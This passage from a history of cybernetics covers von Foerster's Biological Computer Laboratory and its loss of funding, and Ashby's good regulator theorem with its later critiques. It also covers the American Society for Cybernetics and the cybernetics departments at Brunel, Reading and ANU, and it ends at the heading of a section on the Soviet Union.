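Much of the early work concerned self-organizing systems, whose parts fall into order without anyone arranging them. Von Foerster argued that random disturbance could help this happen, an idea he called order from noise. The best known of the machines the laboratory built, Paul Weston's Numa-rete, counted the objects placed on its 400 photocells. All its circuits worked at the same time, and *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"* (Hutchinson, 2004) reports that it easily beat a person at counting irregular shapes. Other projects dealt with white blood cells and with the growth of the world's population. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana visited, and the laboratory's reports included early statements of his theory of autopoiesis, which treats a living thing as a system that continually produces itself.

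The laboratory's publication list has just over a hundred authors, in fields from mathematics and biochemistry to musicology and dance. They were far from working on a shared set of problems. Maturana told Müller in 1998 that he could not remember any meeting of the whole laboratory. Von Foerster talked to every group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand one another, and little besides him connected them. Müller found the same pattern in the citations.

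Outside sponsors paid for nearly all of the laboratory's work. Of the 25 grants it received between 1958 and 1974, 15 came from the Air Force, including 11 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The Navy and the Army gave one each, and the other eight came from civilian agencies and two private foundations. Most grants ran for three years or less. The American armed services then had very large budgets for research with no military purpose, and by Müller's account the laboratory never produced anything that they used. The university covered only a fraction of the costs, and even the secretary's wages came out of research money.

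### Ashby's course

In its first decade the laboratory did almost no teaching. Students earned wages on research projects and followed no set curriculum, so a student could write a doctoral thesis there without having studied cybernetics systematically.

Ashby was an exception, since he taught a one-year course on the subject. In an oral history from the University of Pennsylvania (2023), Klaus Krippendorff recalled buying Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and Ashby's *Introduction to Cybernetics* at Blackwell's in Oxford in the summer of 1959, when his English was "miserable". He said the books settled his career without his knowing it. Ashby's course was one of his reasons for choosing Illinois, so in his case the textbook brought a student to a teacher, as textbooks do in established fields.

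Whether Ashby taught from the book is less clear, but he certainly wrote new material for his classes. *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981), a collection of Ashby's papers, includes eight of his classroom handouts, with titles such as "The Egyptian Steam Engine" and "How Wrong Can You Get?". Another, "Unsolved Problems in Cybernetics, and Subjects for Exploration", covered what the 1956 textbook had lacked. It stayed unpublished until 1981, so for two decades a student needed to be in Urbana to get it.

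Some of Ashby's students did find problems they could work on for years. Krippendorff's personal history, *Ross Ashby's Information Theory*, describes one of these problems. Ashby wanted to use Shannon's measures to analyse complex systems from data, but he and his students ran into difficulties when they extended measures designed for simple systems to systems with many variables. This was a good research problem because it was specific enough to work on and still hard enough to be worthwhile.

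The laboratory's graduates got good jobs, but mostly in other fields, and almost none of those jobs required them to train new cyberneticians. Krippendorff became a scholar of communication at the University of Pennsylvania. Roger Conant joined a department of information engineering at the University of Illinois's Chicago campus. Weston and Murray Babcock, both former students in the laboratory, joined the electrical engineering faculty at Illinois. Umpleby went to George Washington University and remained a cybernetician, though largely through a society rather than a department.

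Ashby seems to have left Urbana at about the time the laboratory's funding began to decline. Müller writes that he held his Illinois professorship until 1972, but a footnote to a 1970 paper already gives his address as University College, Cardiff.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result to come out of Ashby's teaching is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The law of requisite variety sets a minimum for how many responses a regulator needs, but it leaves open what form they must take, which is the question Conant and Ashby took up. Designers of airport traffic control, for instance, often began by building a model of the traffic, and nobody knew whether this was necessary or just one approach.

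Conant had already divided regulators into two kinds. An error-controlled regulator, such as a household thermostat, acts only after the variable it controls has deviated, so some variation always gets through. A cause-controlled regulator responds to the disturbance itself and can in principle be perfect. Conant and Ashby's example of the second kind was a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the brain cools.

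The set-up of the theorem is Ashby's old table of moves and outcomes with probabilities added. The system is in some state s, with probability p(s). The regulator makes a response r, and together they produce an outcome z = ψ(r, s), where ψ stands for the table. The regulator's behaviour consists of the probabilities p(r|s), meaning how likely it is to make each response in each state. Regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

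H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as small as it can be.

Most of the proof lies in one lemma, which is that a successful regulator never lets the same state lead to two different outcomes. Suppose it did. In state s it sometimes makes response r₁, which gives z₁, and sometimes r₂, which gives z₂. Let p be the total probability of z₁ and q that of z₂, with p at least as large as q. Now change the regulator so that it makes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often, which moves a small probability δ from z₂ to z₁. The entropy changes at the rate

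dH/dδ = log[(q − δ)/(p + δ)],

which is negative, because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. The new regulator therefore has a lower entropy than the one that was supposed to have the lowest, which is a contradiction.

*A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator's response gives the outcome z₁. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that gives z₁ and one that gives z₃. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses a response that gives z₁, the entropy is zero.

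A regulator may still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator unnecessarily complex, since the random choice makes no difference to the outcome, and replaced it with a fixed choice. Each state of the system then has exactly one response, so the regulator's responses are a function h from S to R. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators acts as a function of the system's state. They called a regulator of this kind a model of the system, and concluded that the brain "must" model its environment.

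The difficulty is the word "model", because a function may send every state to the same response. In Ashby's own exercise about the butler, if the only possible guests are Mr A and Mr C, who both drink sherry, a butler who pours sherry for everyone satisfies either guest. His regulation is perfect and could not be simpler, so he is a "model" of the guests, although nobody could learn from his behaviour which of them had arrived. The criterion of success is also odd, because a butler who serves everyone whisky, which neither man drinks, reduces the entropy to zero by making disappointment certain.

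Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, although the paper begins with a regulator that receives information about the disturbance. This assumption makes modelling trivial, because a regulator that copies the state it sees would count as modelling the system. Even when the regulator has to infer the state, the theorem shows only that it behaves as if it worked out the state first, just as someone who looks up sums in a printed table gives the same answers as someone who does the arithmetic.

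Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, and that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition of a model. In the final paragraph they mentioned the theorem's qualifications in a parenthesis, but then applied the result to the brain without showing that the brain meets them.

Later writers have tried to prove a result closer to the title's claim. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives information in two stages and must store the shortest adequate summary of the first before learning from the second which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, that summary contains exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states, and so deserves to be called a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator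 Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, started from simulated creatures that manage their tasks with no apparent model. They proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, as the sherry-pouring butler's would be, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system.

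The paper reflects well on Ashby's teaching. Its proof uses conditional probability, Shannon's entropy and Ashby's table of outcomes, most of which a reader could learn from Parts II and III of the 1956 textbook. With that core and Ashby as teacher, a student could reach a result that people still argue about more than fifty years later, and that more than 1,700 later works had cited by 2024. But there was no department of cybernetics to correct the proof, teach the corrected version and set the next problem, and the argument has continued in other fields. Santa Fe Institute Press reprinted the paper among the founding papers of complexity science, with a commentary, *Requisite Complexity*, in which Crutchfield describes today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. Neural network researchers are also interested in the theorem, though *What Does it Mean for a Neural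 Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds its premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

### How the laboratory ended

Conant and Ashby acknowledged funding for the theorem from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research under grant 70-1865, the last Air Force money the laboratory received.

By then the laboratory was moving away from work of this kind. In 1968–69 von Foerster, Maturana and the composer Herbert Brün taught a course in "Heuristics". The students shared responsibility for the course and jointly wrote its final product, *The Whole University Catalogue*. Parents' groups protested about obscenity and drugs, and von Foerster had to defend himself at a hearing. A course of 1973–74, "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", followed the same plan, and its students assembled a large compendium of definitions and reprinted articles. Ashby had given beginners problems with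 answers, whereas von Foerster asked his students to produce the book themselves. This was generous teaching, but a newcomer elsewhere could not easily repeat it.

In explaining how the money ran out, Umpleby stresses the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the Vietnam War to limit the armed services' research money to work with a military purpose. By his account, Congress wanted to calm the campuses, but war research kept its funding while laboratories like von Foerster's lost theirs. Müller's 2000 history gives the same explanation but credits Umpleby for it, so it is not independent evidence.

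Müller later revised his account in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, after reading the letters that von Foerster and his wife Mai exchanged with Gotthard Günther, a philosopher who had worked on logic at the laboratory, and Günther's wife. The letters point to a more specific cause. Around the end of 1969 the Air Force closed the directorate for information sciences in its research office and removed Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, two civilians there who had supported unusual projects for years. Ernst von Glasersfeld, whom they supported at the University of Georgia, had been promised more money and another assistant, but on 6 January he received a telegram telling him that there had been no money since December. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote that he was in Washington nearly every second week looking for money, and that everyone there feared dismissal. He was also trying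 to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs.

The two accounts are compatible, since a new law may well have been the reason, or the excuse, for closing a directorate that paid for philosophy and logic. But neither is a sufficient explanation. The Air Force funded von Foerster for a further two years from October 1970, after both the law and the closure, so his funding ended less suddenly than Glasersfeld's or Günther's. The amendment also applied only to military money, so it cannot explain why civilian agencies refused him too.

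The laboratory applied to the Office of Education for $139,000 in 1970 and to the National Science Foundation twice, the second time for $917,841 over four years. It planned a public information system that people could question in everyday language, with each question added to the database. Müller sees the system as an anticipation of the internet. One reviewer, a specialist in perception, thought the proposed machines could not cope with what was already known about human cognition. Another, a computer expert, wanted a different programming language, and a third found the whole proposal "incredible". Each judged it by the standards of a single discipline, and there was no panel of cyberneticians to review it. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* adds that American agencies had money for computing but were unfamiliar with the philosophy and neurophysiology behind research on cognition.

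Müller's evidence suggests that the university contributed to the decline, although he concludes that a lack of funding was the only cause. Grants had always run out, and a department that wanted the laboratory could have kept a secretary and one or two posts. By August 1972 von Foerster was paying the secretary himself. In May 1973, after the last government office had turned him down, he told his wife that he did not want to spend his old age teaching introductory electrical engineering, the work the department had left for him. When he told the department's head, Edward Jordan, that he was leaving, he thought he heard a sigh of relief. No successor was available.

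Writers date the end anywhere between 1974 and 1976, depending on which event they have in mind.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1970 | Günther's last Air Force grant ran out. |
| September 1972 | The laboratory's last Air Force grant ran out. |
| Summer 1974 | Von Foerster told Jordan he would leave in the autumn. The last grant of any kind, from a private foundation for the student compendium, ended on 31 August. |
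| 1975 | Hutchinson dates both the closure and the retirement to this year. By July the von Foersters were staying in Pescadero, California. |
| 1976 | The laboratory finished winding down, two years after von Foerster's notice, even for doctoral students who had not completed their degrees. Umpleby dates the retirement to this year, as does the Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, a University of Illinois exhibit. |

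The year von Foerster retired is slightly unclear. He used to say that he had retired on his 65th birthday, in 1976, but his wife, Mai, was already writing about his retirement as a fact in October 1974. He may have stayed formally on the staff until he reached the usual age. In the summer of 1974 he still had twelve graduate students and kept an office to see them in. In July 1975 Mai compared him to an amputee with phantom pains, because he still tried to answer everyone who wrote to the laboratory for help. Ten years after the laboratory closed, according to one visitor whom Müller cites, nobody at Illinois remembered it.

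### The society and its journal

After the laboratory closed, American cybernetics still had a professional society, which could run a journal and hold meetings where students might find employers. The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, by a cybernetics luncheon club in Washington rather than by the people who had attended those conferences. After the presidential campaign of 1960, with its talk of a "missile gap", some officials in Washington had begun to worry about a "cybernetics gap", because the Soviet government was funding the field generously. The club's members included people from the Atomic Energy Commission, the computer makers Univac and IBM, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and it held the founding ceremony at the Cosmos Club.

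The extent of the CIA's role in the society's founding is uncertain. Umpleby only lists a CIA employee, Jack Ford, among those at the lunches. David Auerbach, in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), wrote that fear of the gap led the agency to create the society. Moritz Ingwersen, in the British Society for Literature and Science's review *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*, wrote of the agency's "covert patronage". Both were summarizing Kline's book, so they amount to one source, though a well-researched one. Ford's presence fits either version. On any of these accounts, the society began as a Cold War response to a rival's spending, which gave it no particular reason to build degree courses.

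The society held its first conference in 1967, at the National Bureau of Standards in Maryland. Margaret Mead, who had been at the Macy conferences, said there that the original hope had failed. She and her colleagues had expected a common language that would let people work across disciplines on complicated human problems. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said. For a while Wiener's book had looked like the start of a new way of thinking, but that promise was not fulfilled. She suggested that cyberneticians apply what they knew about communication to how they communicated with one another. Mead had taken part in the original effort and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. She was speaking before the Mansfield Amendment, while the Illinois laboratory was at its busiest, so the loss of Air Force money did not cause the original group's breakup.

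A grant from the National Science Foundation helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In the early 1970s the society's officers fell out with the publisher. They took the dispute to arbitration and lost, and the publisher continued the journal without them. The journal printed mainly engineering papers, while the society's members were turning towards biology and the social sciences. Members could still publish the newer work in the society's own periodical, *Cybernetics Forum*, where von Foerster published a paper in 1976. In the early 1980s the society renewed its links with the journal, by then renamed *Cybernetics and Systems*.

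In the late 1970s the society held no meetings. Its officers in Washington had quarrelled, and a rival body, the American Cybernetics Association, operated from Philadelphia. Former members of the Illinois laboratory went to the meetings of the Society for General Systems Research instead. Umpleby kept a group of them in touch through an early computer network, and another National Science Foundation grant paid for the telephone lines. When that grant ended, their universities declined to pay the bills. A few years later the American Society for Cybernetics and its rival reunited, keeping the society's name and adopting the rival's by-laws. Membership usually stayed below 400.

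At the society's 1974 meeting in Philadelphia, von Foerster had introduced the term "second-order cybernetics" for a branch of the field that includes the observer in the system under study. *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond* (Whitaker, 2003) traces the idea to conversations between von Foerster and Mead. Von Foerster described the older work as the cybernetics of observed systems and the new work as the cybernetics of observing systems. An engineer taking the older approach would ask whether a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, while someone taking the newer one would also ask who chose the room as the system and 20 degrees as the goal, and how that person came to know anything about either. In the News-Gazette's *Stuart Umpleby*, Umpleby says von Foerster's reason was to make scientists acknowledge that human beings do all science.

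It is fair to ask this question of Ashby's cybernetics, in which the investigator chooses where to draw the boundaries. Virgo and colleagues, coming from mathematics, also found that they could not define a regulator's model without bringing in an observer. But second-order cybernetics gave up the textbook's main advantage for teaching, exercises whose answers readers can check independently, such as Ashby's problem about a general and ten enemy divisions. It is hard to imagine a graded exercise of that kind on the role of the observer.

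The new branch found its audience outside engineering. After moving to California, von Foerster lectured regularly at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, where family therapists took up his ideas. Management consultants later did the same, and in Germany the sociologist Niklas Luhmann built some of the ideas into his theory of social systems. The American society also took up the new branch. From the late 1980s its members offered tutorials on first- and second-order cybernetics before other groups' conferences, and by Umpleby's account they were trying to make a scientific revolution. He had published an essay called "On Making a Scientific Revolution" in the Illinois students' compendium of 1974. The cyberneticians took Kuhn's description of how revolutions happen to a working science in crisis and used it as a plan for starting one.

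In 1987, at a conference in St Gallen, Switzerland, the members decided to devote the society almost exclusively to second-order cybernetics. People with other interests left, and membership fell to about 100. By 1990 some of those who remained wanted to move from revolutionary science to a new period of normal science, in which, according to Kuhn, a community no longer argues about its foundations.

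## University departments of cybernetics at Brunel, Reading and Canberra

Students at the Illinois laboratory followed no set curriculum, but three universities in Britain and Australia each wrote one and taught it in a department named for cybernetics. Brunel University, on the western edge of London, began in 1968, Reading in the 1960s and the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2021. All three traced the field back to Wiener, but they taught largely different courses.

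### Brunel: a department for postgraduates

Frank George read Wiener's *Cybernetics* as a Cambridge student in the late 1940s and decided to make his career in the subject. He spent fifteen years in the philosophy and psychology department at Bristol, where he supervised research students in cybernetics, and left in 1964 to run a company that applied cybernetic ideas to training. Elstob (1998), in *Frank George*, an appreciation of a late friend and colleague, describes how the institute at Brunel was then founded. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management and was directing strategy at the International Publishing Corporation (IPC), promoted the idea of a national institute. In 1968 Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, backed it. IPC helped fund it, and Brunel, which had only recently become a university, housed it. George became head of the institute with a full-time chair,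 and Gordon Pask, author of the 1961 survey, took a part-time one.

Research students came from Britain and abroad, and within a few years the institute became a full department that taught only postgraduates. In one respect this was a better start than von Foerster's, because Brunel made cybernetics one of its own departments.

The fullest record of what George and his colleagues thought a cybernetician should know is the Cybernetics Society's *Syllabus of taught course for research students* (2003), an archived copy. The syllabus has no date, but it still has the institute's name at the top, and the language-processing programs it lists come from the 1960s. There are fifteen courses in three groups:

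- The first group has two introductions to cybernetics, then logic, scientific method and information theory.
- The second has the history of the field, natural systems, human psychology and two courses on teaching by machine.
- The third has philosophical issues, management, automata, artificial intelligence and recursive functions, the mathematical theory of what a step-by-step procedure can compute.

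Ashby's name appears once in the fifteen courses, in the one on artificial intelligence, next to Grey Walter's. The law of requisite variety appears twice, each time as one item in a long list. His ideas appear more often than his name. One introductory topic covers input, output, internal state and tables of transitions, which is the method of Part I of his Introduction. The next covers the homeostat and "ultra-stability", his word for that machine's way of finding a stable arrangement. About seven of the 82 numbered topics relate to his work, even counting those that share only a few terms with it.

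Mathematical logic had a much larger share. The courses on logic, automata and recursive functions covered 18 topics, including the standard results of Gödel, Turing and Church. Psychology and teaching covered another 17, drawing on B. F. Skinner and other pioneers of programmed learning, who broke a lesson into small steps and tested the student at each one. The management course included queuing theory, linear programming and dynamic programming from operational research. Some of these choices, such as the detailed account of how to train teleprinter operators, seem to reflect who was there. George had studied mathematics and philosophy and had run a training company, and Pask built teaching machines.

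The syllabus is also repetitive. Turing machines, the propositional calculus and the history of cybernetics each appear in three courses. It looks as though several lecturers had each written a course from the beginning, which is what Kuhn expected of writers in a field without a paradigm. The topics with checkable answers, such as proof by truth table or the capacity of a code, were mostly also taught to students of mathematics or engineering. The course on philosophical issues was more distinctively cybernetic. Its questions included whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer, whether a computer can mean what it says, and whether an artefact can have a sense of humour. These suit a seminar, but two examiners could easily disagree about the answers.

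Ashby was much more important in Brunel's other course, a two-year part-time master's degree. The Cybernetics Society's *MSc in Cybernetics* (2003) lists fourteen components. One of them, "Machines, Variety and Control", concentrated on Ashby and on Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of goal-directed behaviour. It covered transformation and change, then the formal idea of a machine, coupling, feedback and stability, and finally variety, constraint and the law of requisite variety. Ashby's chapters follow the same order, from "Change" and "The Determinate Machine" through "Stability" to "Quantity of Variety" and "Requisite Variety". In a practical class, students experimented with simple cybernetic machines and built some, including homeostats and the small wheeled robots that Grey Walter called tortoises.

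Brunel had a common core, and a graduate of its MSc could probably have worked Ashby's exercises. The other components, like the research students' courses, ranged widely and included ergonomics, psychotherapy, share-price prediction and computer models of voting. Artificial intelligence took up most of the time given to artefacts. George held that artificial intelligence belonged inside cybernetics and should not become a separate field. The lecturers emphasized machines that learn in a real environment because this suited "cybernetic philosophy".

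The department lost its independence in the first wave of university cuts in the early 1980s. According to Elstob, it was widely believed at the time that a department with fewer than about fifteen academics was uneconomical and ought to merge. Cybernetics became a division of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Electronics. George, by then over 60, left to write and edit journals. By 2003 neither course was running.

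Elstob, writing in memory of a friend, thought the department was flourishing until then. That is compatible with its closure, because the rule was based on size, not on how well a department was doing. Cybernetics was vulnerable to the rule partly because it was designed without undergraduates, which made it hard to grow to fifteen staff. Its students already had degrees in other subjects. Elstob himself had discovered cybernetics as a physics undergraduate.

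### Reading: Wiener's definition and an engineer's timetable

Reading did teach undergraduates, and its department lasted much longer. The university gave the physicist Peter Fellgett a chair of cybernetics in the 1960s, and it still had a cybernetics department four decades later. The University of Reading's *Cybernetics Robot Rally* (2005), which announces a display of robots designed by the department's students, calls the department "world-renowned".

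The University of Reading's undergraduate degree took three years. The specification for students who entered in 2014, *BSc Cybernetics* (2016), begins by explaining that the programme covers both natural and technological systems, in keeping with Wiener's phrase about the animal and the machine. The university had used nearly the same sentence about its master's degree in *MSc Cybernetics* (2006). The undergraduate timetable resembles that of an engineering degree. Students needed 360 credits, 270 of them from compulsory modules.

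| Compulsory modules | Credits |
|---|---|
| Programming, software engineering, computer applications | 60 |
| Signal processing, microprocessors and digital systems, sensors | 50 |
| Individual project | 40 |
| Control systems, system identification, state space methods | 30 |
| Engineering mathematics | 20 |
| Cybernetics and Circuits | 20 |
| System design and project management | 20 |
| Neural networks, robots and mechanics | 20 |
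| Social, legal and ethical aspects of science and engineering | 10 |

Only one module, Cybernetics and Circuits, had cybernetics in its title. The animal half of Wiener's definition received even less attention. Judging by the titles, the only module about living things was Neuroscience, a 10-credit final-year option that students could skip for Mechatronics or Virtual Reality. Titles are an imperfect guide, since Cybernetics and Circuits may have covered feedback in animals and the project could have been about almost anything.

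Reading's degree covered more of the machine half of cybernetics than its rare use of the word suggests. The final-year module on system identification dealt with the black box, which Ashby had covered in Part I. State space methods describe a system by its present state and how that state changes, as Ashby does at the start of Part I. Reading taught these methods with the continuous mathematics that Ashby had avoided, to students who arrived with good grades in mathematics and in physics or electronics. Students who passed would have known much of Part I in a more powerful form, perhaps without having heard of Ashby. The law of requisite variety has no obvious place in any of the compulsory modules. The nearest thing to the old ambition of a general science is one item in the list of intellectual skills, the ability to "transfer appropriate knowledge and methods from one topic in cybernetics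 to another".

Reading's students got a qualification that employers understood. The Institution of Engineering and Technology and the Institute of Measurement and Control accredited the BSc, and its graduates could apply to become Chartered Engineers after some years of experience and any further study they needed. More than forty employers came to present work placements during a careers week at the end of the first year. The university said that graduates went to large companies, often in information technology, to smaller firms and consultancies, or into research. It planned to apply for accreditation of the master's degree in 2008. *Postgraduate Courses*, a course directory, lists terahertz technology alongside biological cybernetics among the 18 modules from which master's students chose 12.

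By 2014 cybernetics at Reading was one of several subjects in a School of Systems Engineering. That December the school had disappointing results in the national assessment of university research, and the university began a review. According to the university's *University Executive Board recommends major reorganisation of Systems Engineering* (2015), the school had lost £1.94 million in 2013–14, and nearly 60 per cent of its undergraduates were on the BSc in Computer Science. Enrolments on almost all other courses were "generally too low to run as viable programmes", although many of the strongest researchers worked in those smaller subjects.

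The University of Reading's council accepted the recommendations on 13 July 2015 (University of Reading, *Major reorganisation of Systems Engineering activity approved*, 2015). The BSc in Cybernetics took no new students from 2016. The university promised to teach enrolled students to the end of their degrees, and it moved the cybernetics and robotics it wanted to keep into a new Department of Bio-Engineering in the School of Biological Sciences. At worst, 15 academic and 20 support posts would be lost, according to the BBC's *Reading University Systems Engineering School to close*.

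The deficit belonged to the whole school, and the university published no separate account for cybernetics, so the figures do not show how much of the loss came from cybernetics or that the subject itself was failing. The same decision also ended Reading's degrees in electronic engineering, robotics, information technology and artificial intelligence. Dropping artificial intelligence for lack of demand in 2015 now looks very badly timed, which suggests that one university's enrolments are a weak guide to a subject's future. The closures affected cybernetics more than electronic engineering, which applicants could still study at dozens of other British universities. Very few places still offered a first degree in cybernetics.

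### Canberra: a new school with an old name

The ANU School of Cybernetics did not descend from any of the earlier departments. In 2017 the university's vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, recruited Genevieve Bell, an Australian anthropologist who had worked for Intel for twenty years. Schmidt wanted engineers who also thought about the human side of their work, a challenge Bell described as "combining engineering with design thinking and ethics" in an interview quoted in The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*. The master's degree took its first students in 2019. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* says the School was established in January 2021. Its corporate and government supporters since then have included Microsoft, KPMG, the Commonwealth Bank and the Department of Defence. Bell was its director until 2023, according to ANU, and became vice-chancellor in 2024.

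The ANU School of Cybernetics launched publicly in November 2022 with an exhibition of historic and contemporary works. Its *ANU stages exhibition that features Emmy Award-winning and MoMa-displayed works* (2022) presents the exhibition as part of an effort to "re/fit" cybernetics for the present century and make it a tool for steering through large social changes. The School's founders were worried about new technology, especially AI, and wanted people who could help build such systems and judge whether and how to use them. The old name suited that purpose because it joined engineering to biology and anthropology.

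The ANU School of Cybernetics' current degree, the *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, lasts a year and admits at most 20 students. Half of the 48 units go to building cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. A quarter goes to case studies of how people plan, operate and maintain such systems, and a quarter to a course called "Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems". The degree also includes a 140-hour placement. Applicants may come from any discipline and need no coding experience, though students learn some Python. Each applicant submits a piece of work in any form, and past submissions have included songs, poems and animations as well as essays.

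In the course on framing questions, ANU asks students to start by framing questions about a system and its parts instead of identifying and solving problems. Ashby's method is nearly the reverse, since he gives the reader a well-defined problem with an answer to look up. Someone deciding whether a hospital should install a new system may do more good by asking what it is for than by calculating how well it works. Von Foerster raised the same kind of question when he asked who chose 20 degrees for the thermostat. But ANU's approach makes assessment harder, and it also makes it harder to build up a shared body of solved problems.

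*Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, reported from leaked data that 91 per cent of the grades awarded between 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions and that nobody had failed. ANU asked the newspaper to retract the article, but the editors kept it and amended points unrelated to the grades. The university said that small cohorts often do better, which is plausible for twenty people whom the School has picked from a competitive field. Still, an employer can learn little from grades when nearly everyone receives the top mark.

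Judging by the published course descriptions, Ashby has only a small part in the teaching at the ANU School of Cybernetics. The framing course has no prescribed text. Its seven sample readings include an anthropologist's study of AI engineers, a patent, a podcast, an artwork and the 1966 memo in which Seymour Papert proposed to tackle computer vision as a summer project. None of these samples is by Ashby or Wiener, though either may appear elsewhere in the year. An earlier course on the history and key concepts of cybernetics, which ANU no longer offers, was built around Wiener and also had no set text. *A creative research space*, a page about the School's studio, includes Ashby's homeostat among several examples of learning by making things. The School gives more attention to his machine than to his textbook, whereas Brunel's master's students had both.

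### Canberra's accounts in 2026

In 2026 the journalist Julie Hare made the School's finances public, using leaked documents. In 2023 it had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students and an income of $258,000 from fees, donations and research, against costs of $7 million. The Hare Report mentions discrepancies in the documents, which its sources attributed mostly to rounding. The main figures are consistent, since the cost per student ($237,000) and the margin (minus 2,494 per cent) both imply total costs of about $6.7 million. In the same year the university's School of Computing took in $60 million and spent $35 million.

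Hare puts the dropout rate at 30 per cent, based on 89 graduates out of 121 people who have enrolled since 2019. The 32 people who have not graduated are 26 per cent of the total. But she also reports 15 students enrolled this semester and eight more who are active without being enrolled. If the 121 includes those 23, only nine people have left without a degree, or about 7 per cent.

A former senior academic at ANU told Hare that losses alone should not settle the matter, because the university budgets by college and can use the surplus from computing to support a small programme that it considers strategic, as universities often do. The School therefore depends on the continued support of the university's leaders, and the leadership has changed. In October 2024, with Bell as vice-chancellor, ANU began a programme to cut its annual costs by $250 million. Australia's national audit office,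 the ANAO, found in 2026 that the university's council had approved that target without clear evidence that it was necessary or achievable. Bell resigned in September 2025. The chancellor, Bishop (2025), told staff in *Message from the Chancellor* that Bell would take leave and then return to the School.

ANU told the Australian Senate that the School of Cybernetics had taken the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a reduction of about 30 per cent in headcount. Hare's internal figures for 2023 to September 2025 show a smaller drop of 21 per cent, with academic staff rising from 18 to 22 and other staff falling from 20 to eight. The ANU's *VC's staff update* also set out the plan to turn the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics into the College of Systems and Society, which removed "cybernetics" from the college's name. Since the savings programme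 covered the whole university and rested on poor evidence, the cuts are weak evidence of what anyone thought of cybernetics as a subject.

In other ways the School is healthier than the accounts suggest. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) reports that two students received the first PhDs in January 2026. Both had already taken the School's master's degree. Lorenn Ruster wrote about responsible AI practices in entrepreneurial organizations. Ned Cooper wrote about public participation in machine learning and went on to a research post in human–AI interaction at Cornell. The ANU's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor* advertised a tenure-track post in emerging technology and social robotics, with applications closing in September 2026. Suitable backgrounds included robotics, human–computer interaction, policy, design theory and futures studies,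 but not cybernetics, although applicants had to explain in a covering letter how their expertise related to it. The School marked the approaching centenary of Stafford Beer's birth in September 2026, exhibited its master's students' projects in October, and has taken applications for 2027.

A field that trains its own students and appoints its own staff meets most of the definition of a lasting discipline. ANU now does both, but its training does not yet supply its staff. Its first doctors of cybernetics are experts in the governance and design of AI, and its next lecturer may never have studied cybernetics. ANU has awarded only two doctorates in the subject so far, so it is too early to expect otherwise.

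### General theory and recognized skills

Canberra's students resemble the readers Ashby had in mind in 1956. Most have a degree and some years of work experience, and the School says that some return to their old employers while others take senior posts in data and AI in government or industry. Brunel's postgraduates also came with a first degree. A general subject suits such people well, because they already have a marketable skill and cybernetics can change how they use it. A department without undergraduates, however, stays small and needs a sponsor, whether a publisher, a minister or a vice-chancellor.

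A school-leaver, by contrast, needs the degree itself to lead to a job. Reading met that need with accreditation and a timetable full of programming and electronics. But its degree then competed with computer science at the same university, which taught some of the same skills under a name that every applicant recognized. The general theory could have set cybernetics apart, but it had the smallest share of the credits. Accreditation may not have forced this, since Reading's students chose 90 credits of options and the university could have offered one on variety and regulation. Perhaps nobody there wanted to teach it, or nobody thought that students would choose it.

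In electrical engineering, the general theory is part of the skill. Nobody can design an amplifier without circuit theory, so an accrediting body that tests amplifier design has to test circuit theory too. Ashby's law is less necessary in practice. It explains why a general with too few signallers must fail, but a control engineer can design a good regulator for a ship or a furnace without ever calculating its variety. A department could therefore drop the law from its degree without any employer noticing.

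Reading seems to have taught the least general cybernetics of the three departments, but it lasted the longest, at about half a century. Brunel was an independent department for roughly a decade, and Canberra's School is in its sixth year. Three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Reading was also the only one with undergraduates, so it may have lasted because of their numbers rather than what it taught them.

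## The Soviet Union and East Germany, where the state built cybernetics institutes

The departments at Brunel, Reading and Canberra each depended on one university and a few sponsors, whereas in the Soviet Union the state sponsored cybernetics. By 1967 a council of the Academy of Sciences was coordinating 500 cybernetic projects at 150 institutions, and the Ukrainian academy had an Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. East Germany opened its own central institute in 1968. These institutions are the main evidence that cybernetics did not fail everywhere, though the strength of that evidence depends on what their staff worked on.

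### A small campaign against cybernetics

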